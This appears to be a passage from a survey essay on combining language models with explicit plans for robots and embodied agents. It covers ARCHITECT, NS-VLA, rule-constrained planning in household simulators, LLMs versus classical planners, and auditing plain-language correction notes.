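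A system can also test its files by acting on them. In *Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance*, Wong, Mao and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose new PDDL actions. For "bring a hot egg to the table", the model might list a step called heat-object that the domain lacks, then write its preconditions and effects when given a second prompt. The system keeps an action only if enough plans include it and it achieves its effect in a high enough fraction of them.

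This score doesn't depend on whether the model understood the request. An agent can therefore learn from experience that its description of heating is wrong, but only the user can tell it that the egg was supposed to be cold. Showing the user the formula is an unreliable way to check for such misunderstandings, because people often misread formulas. For the two blocks, a picture of the planned tower would probably work better.

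### Robot programs and spoken corrections

In Code as Policies (2022), a language model writes a program that calls functions for finding objects and moving a robot's arm. Like a logical form, the program is an expression that a machine can execute, but it specifies actions rather than a goal. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) object in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* that Code as Policies starts from scratch with each instruction and relies on its first attempt being good enough.

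Their own system, ARCHITECT, has Claude Opus 4.6 write the program and revise it after a person comments on a failure, for instance with "grasp the cup from the top". A record of the run helps the model find the line responsible. Chen and colleagues tested it with a real arm on eight tasks, such as closing a drawer and folding a cloth, with ten attempts at each. Averaging their results over the tasks gives:

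| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 17.5% |
| π0 | 27.5% |
| π0.5 | 36.3% |
| ARCHITECT, corrected by a vision-language model | 37.5% |
| ARCHITECT, corrected by a person | 81.3% |

ARCHITECT, in the last row, had an advantage over the others because an expert could correct it for up to five rounds on each task before the test. Without the expert, it did about as well as π0.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from the expert's sentences, which the program let it use without retraining a network.

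The experiment is good evidence that people can correct such a robot, but it doesn't show that they can find faults by reading its code. They only had to watch the arm and describe what went wrong. Some faults wouldn't appear in the code. If the depth camera misjudges the height of a plate, the gripper lets go too early even though the line of code that places the banana is correct. A person who sees the banana drop can diagnose this immediately.

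### A plan carried out by a learned policy

A neural network can also carry out the steps of an explicit plan. Zhu and colleagues' NS-VLA uses a fixed grammar, with no learned parameters, to split an instruction into steps of seven types, such as pick, place and close. "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes three steps: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer and close the drawer. The neural policy receives both the whole instruction and the current step.

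A pointer tracks which step is current. If m is its position, it moves according to this rule:

m ← m + 1 if d ≥ d_min, Γ = 1 and P(done) > 0.5

Here d is the time since the last advance, P(done) is a neural classifier's estimate that the step is complete, and Γ is a check on the gripper. For a pick, Γ is 1 only if the gripper has received the command to close and its fingers are still apart, which implies that something is between them. For a place, the gripper must have held something and then released it. Γ can't show whether a drawer has closed, so advancing the pointer after that step depends on the classifier.

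Zhu and colleagues trained the system on only five demonstrations per task, so its scores are not comparable with those of policies that trained on full datasets. The fair comparison is with VLA-Adapter, the policy that NS-VLA builds on:

| Test | NS-VLA | VLA-Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 76.5% | 71.2% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 42.0% | 29.3% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 51.8% | 45.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, reworded instructions | 56.2% | 48.6% |
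| Real arm, 100 trials each | 60.0% | 40.0% |

The gain on long tasks is uncertain because VLA-Adapter's success varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.6 percentage points over three runs. The readable plan also seems to contribute little while the robot is working, since success on the long tasks fell only from 40.6% to 38.0% without it. Training on separate steps probably helped more, since the policy could learn "pick" from every task that included it. On the real arm, the gap was as large for picking up a single object as for longer tasks, although a one-step plan adds nothing to the instruction.

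The pointer is a less reliable record of events than it appears. The simulator confirmed the corresponding milestone within three chunks of movement for only 68.2% of the pointer's advances, though this was up from 23.2% without the gripper check. The check also doesn't distinguish a bowl from a tin of soup, so Γ is still 1 if the arm picks up the wrong object.

In one example, Zhu and colleagues reworded the bowl instruction to end with "make sure its closed", but the grammar produced only a pick step and a place step. The attempt still succeeded, so the arm presumably closed the drawer, perhaps because the policy also had access to the full instruction. But anyone relying on the plan would have expected the drawer to stay open.

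Chavan and colleagues propose a richer structure, a task graph in which each step has an instruction, conditions that cameras can check, and an assigned performer, who may be a person. For example, the robot might uncover a board, wait until it sees that someone has sprayed the board, and then wipe it. The system stores each decision with its visual evidence in a memory that it never overwrites. An auditor could use this memory to reconstruct what the robot did, but not to identify who taught the robot to do it.

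They have not yet evaluated the complete system. In a first study, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 231 demonstrations of handling instruments and tested how well it followed single steps. Some instructions referred to a "highlighted" container, marked by a ring drawn on the camera image. The robot completed all 25 trials with the ring, but without it put the instrument in the wrong container in 5 of the 10 trials that offered a choice, as expected from guessing. Another version, trained to focus on the marked places, completed all 25 trials without a ring when the instruction specified left or right.

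### Networks on both sides of the plan

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* uses one model to build the planner's initial state and to suggest actions. The model first explores a simulated home by choosing where to go, what to open and when to look more closely. It proposes facts such as inside(apple, fridge), but a program accepts a relation between objects only if several views or a successful interaction support it.

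The model then writes a plan under PDDL rules. Before each action, the software blocks every action whose preconditions are not all satisfied. Suppose the apple is in a closed fridge, and the model gives "take the apple" a probability of 0.6, "open the fridge" 0.3 and "go to the sink" 0.1. The rules exclude taking the apple, so the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25. In practice, the software does this for each token. A search procedure compares possible continuations, because an allowed action may still not lead to the goal.

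The tests covered 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, two household simulators. The Qwen models had between 4 and 27 billion parameters.

| Method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, Qwen3.5 4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Full system, Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Rules without search, 27B | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search without rules, 27B | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Direct control, 27B | 62.5% | 26.9% |
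| Direct control, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

The small model with rules and search did better than a model almost seven times its size that controlled the simulator directly. Nearly all the remaining failures came from the exploration stage, for instance when the model failed to detect a fork that blended into the tabletop.

These results are strong evidence for combining rules with search, but the tests left out two difficult parts of a taught robot's job. A fixed program converted each benchmark's formal goal into the planner's goal, so the system never had to interpret a user's sentence. The simulator also carried out actions like opening a fridge, so the system didn't need learned skills to move an arm.

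### What can go wrong under a correct plan

Builders of these systems hope to combine the flexibility of neural networks with explicit plans that people can inspect. They succeed in part, but the plan doesn't cover translating the request or carrying out the movements. Suppose a robot translates 95% of requests correctly, always finds a valid plan for its goal, and completes each of seven movements 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, it finishes about 77% of its tasks (0.95 × 0.97⁷), and its plan passes validation even when it fails.

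| System | What a person can read | What the readable part can miss |
|---|---|---|
| VAL | the steps of each taught procedure | a wrong match between a new request and a procedure |
| LLM+P | the goal, facts and action rules | a difference between the goal and what the user meant |
| ARCHITECT | the program and saved corrections | errors in the vision and grasping tools it calls |
| NS-VLA | the plan and the current step | a wrong object in the gripper |
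| *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* | the initial facts and the plan | objects that the camera never picked out |

A user who spots a translation error can reject the goal before the robot moves. A poor grasp is harder to correct, because editing the plan doesn't change the network that controls the grasp. In NS-VLA, one network performs every type of step, so fine-tuning it to pick things up more carefully could also change how it closes drawers. Lorang and colleagues train a separate network for each action, so fine-tuning one skill doesn't change the others. For a household, this separation may be more useful than a display of the current step, though it gives up the benefit of learning similar movements together.

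### Does the agent still need a planner?

Language models used to be poor planners. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, March 2025) stated that these models "fail to plan reliably" even with a detailed definition of the task. The paper instead had a language model write Python code to guide a conventional planner's search. Poor guidance can slow the search, but it can't make the planner break the rules of the domain.

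The same researchers have since changed their view. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which they later updated with newer models, tests language models on new tasks based on the latest International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the strongest conventional planner solved 234. GPT-5 performed about as well as the planners, while GPT-3.5 had solved none.

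This removes the old argument that language models can't plan, but the explicit domain is still necessary. The tasks came with descriptions of the rules, and a validator checked every solution against them. A taught agent could work the same way, with a language model proposing plans and a validator rejecting invalid ones, so each accepted plan would be guaranteed to obey the stated rules. Unlike a complete planner, the agent couldn't establish that no plan exists, which matters when a user has taught rules that conflict. To prove something about every possible plan, an auditor would still need a model checker and the action descriptions.

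Corrêa and colleagues also replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with arbitrary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive but solved fewer tasks, so the names' usual meanings had been helping it to some extent. Those meanings could mislead it when a user teaches a rule that goes against common sense. A conventional planner would not have this problem, because it uses only the domain file's definition of a name such as *red*.

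Planning is also less reliable when the model has to discover what it can do. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests long tasks with large collections of software tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.06% accuracy, while most other models scored below 60%. The benchmark doesn't involve robots or compare the models with conventional planners.

*Embo-Harness* (2026) tested robots controlled directly by a frontier model. It compared letting the model plan as it went with first making a separate call to divide the task into subtasks. The extra call took more time and didn't improve performance, though a user might still want it in order to read the subtasks before the arm moves. The experiment didn't include a PDDL planner, so it isn't evidence against using one.

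### Notes in plain language

If a language model can both plan and write code, a user's lessons might be able to stay in plain English. ARCHITECT already does much of this. It turns each correction into a short English rule or a code pattern, saves it in a library, and loads the whole library before writing the next program.

Chen and colleagues tested the library of saved corrections with six people, who first helped the robot stand a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. Without the saved corrections or further help, the robot failed the box task for all six participants. With the corrections from the cup task, it succeeded for four. When participants could also correct the robot during the box task, the library reduced average requests for help from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. The two tasks were very similar and the group was small, but the saved corrections clearly did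 more than make the robot repeat a fixed movement.

Notes have an advantage for the person who taught the agent, who can read "Grasp the cup from the top" without training and could correct it in a text editor. Saving the user's own words also avoids committing the agent to a mistaken translation. A formula that requires every blue block to have a red one on top fixes one reading of the lesson, but a better model could later reinterpret the original sentence.

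The same freedom makes a note hard to audit. The language model interprets the note again each time it writes a program, so the same words may lead to different behaviour after an update or alongside different notes. A solver can't detect that three block-building rules conflict until they are translated from English into logical forms. Loading every note becomes less practical as the library grows to thousands, and retrieving only some of them can miss the one that matters.

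Chen and colleagues did not compare their notes with formal rules, so the choice between the two has to depend on what each lesson is for. A note is probably enough to record a better way to hold a cup, because the user will see if the robot ignores it. For "never leave the burner on with nothing on it", the agent should store both the sentence and a formula, so that a person can compare the two and a program can check every plan against the formula.
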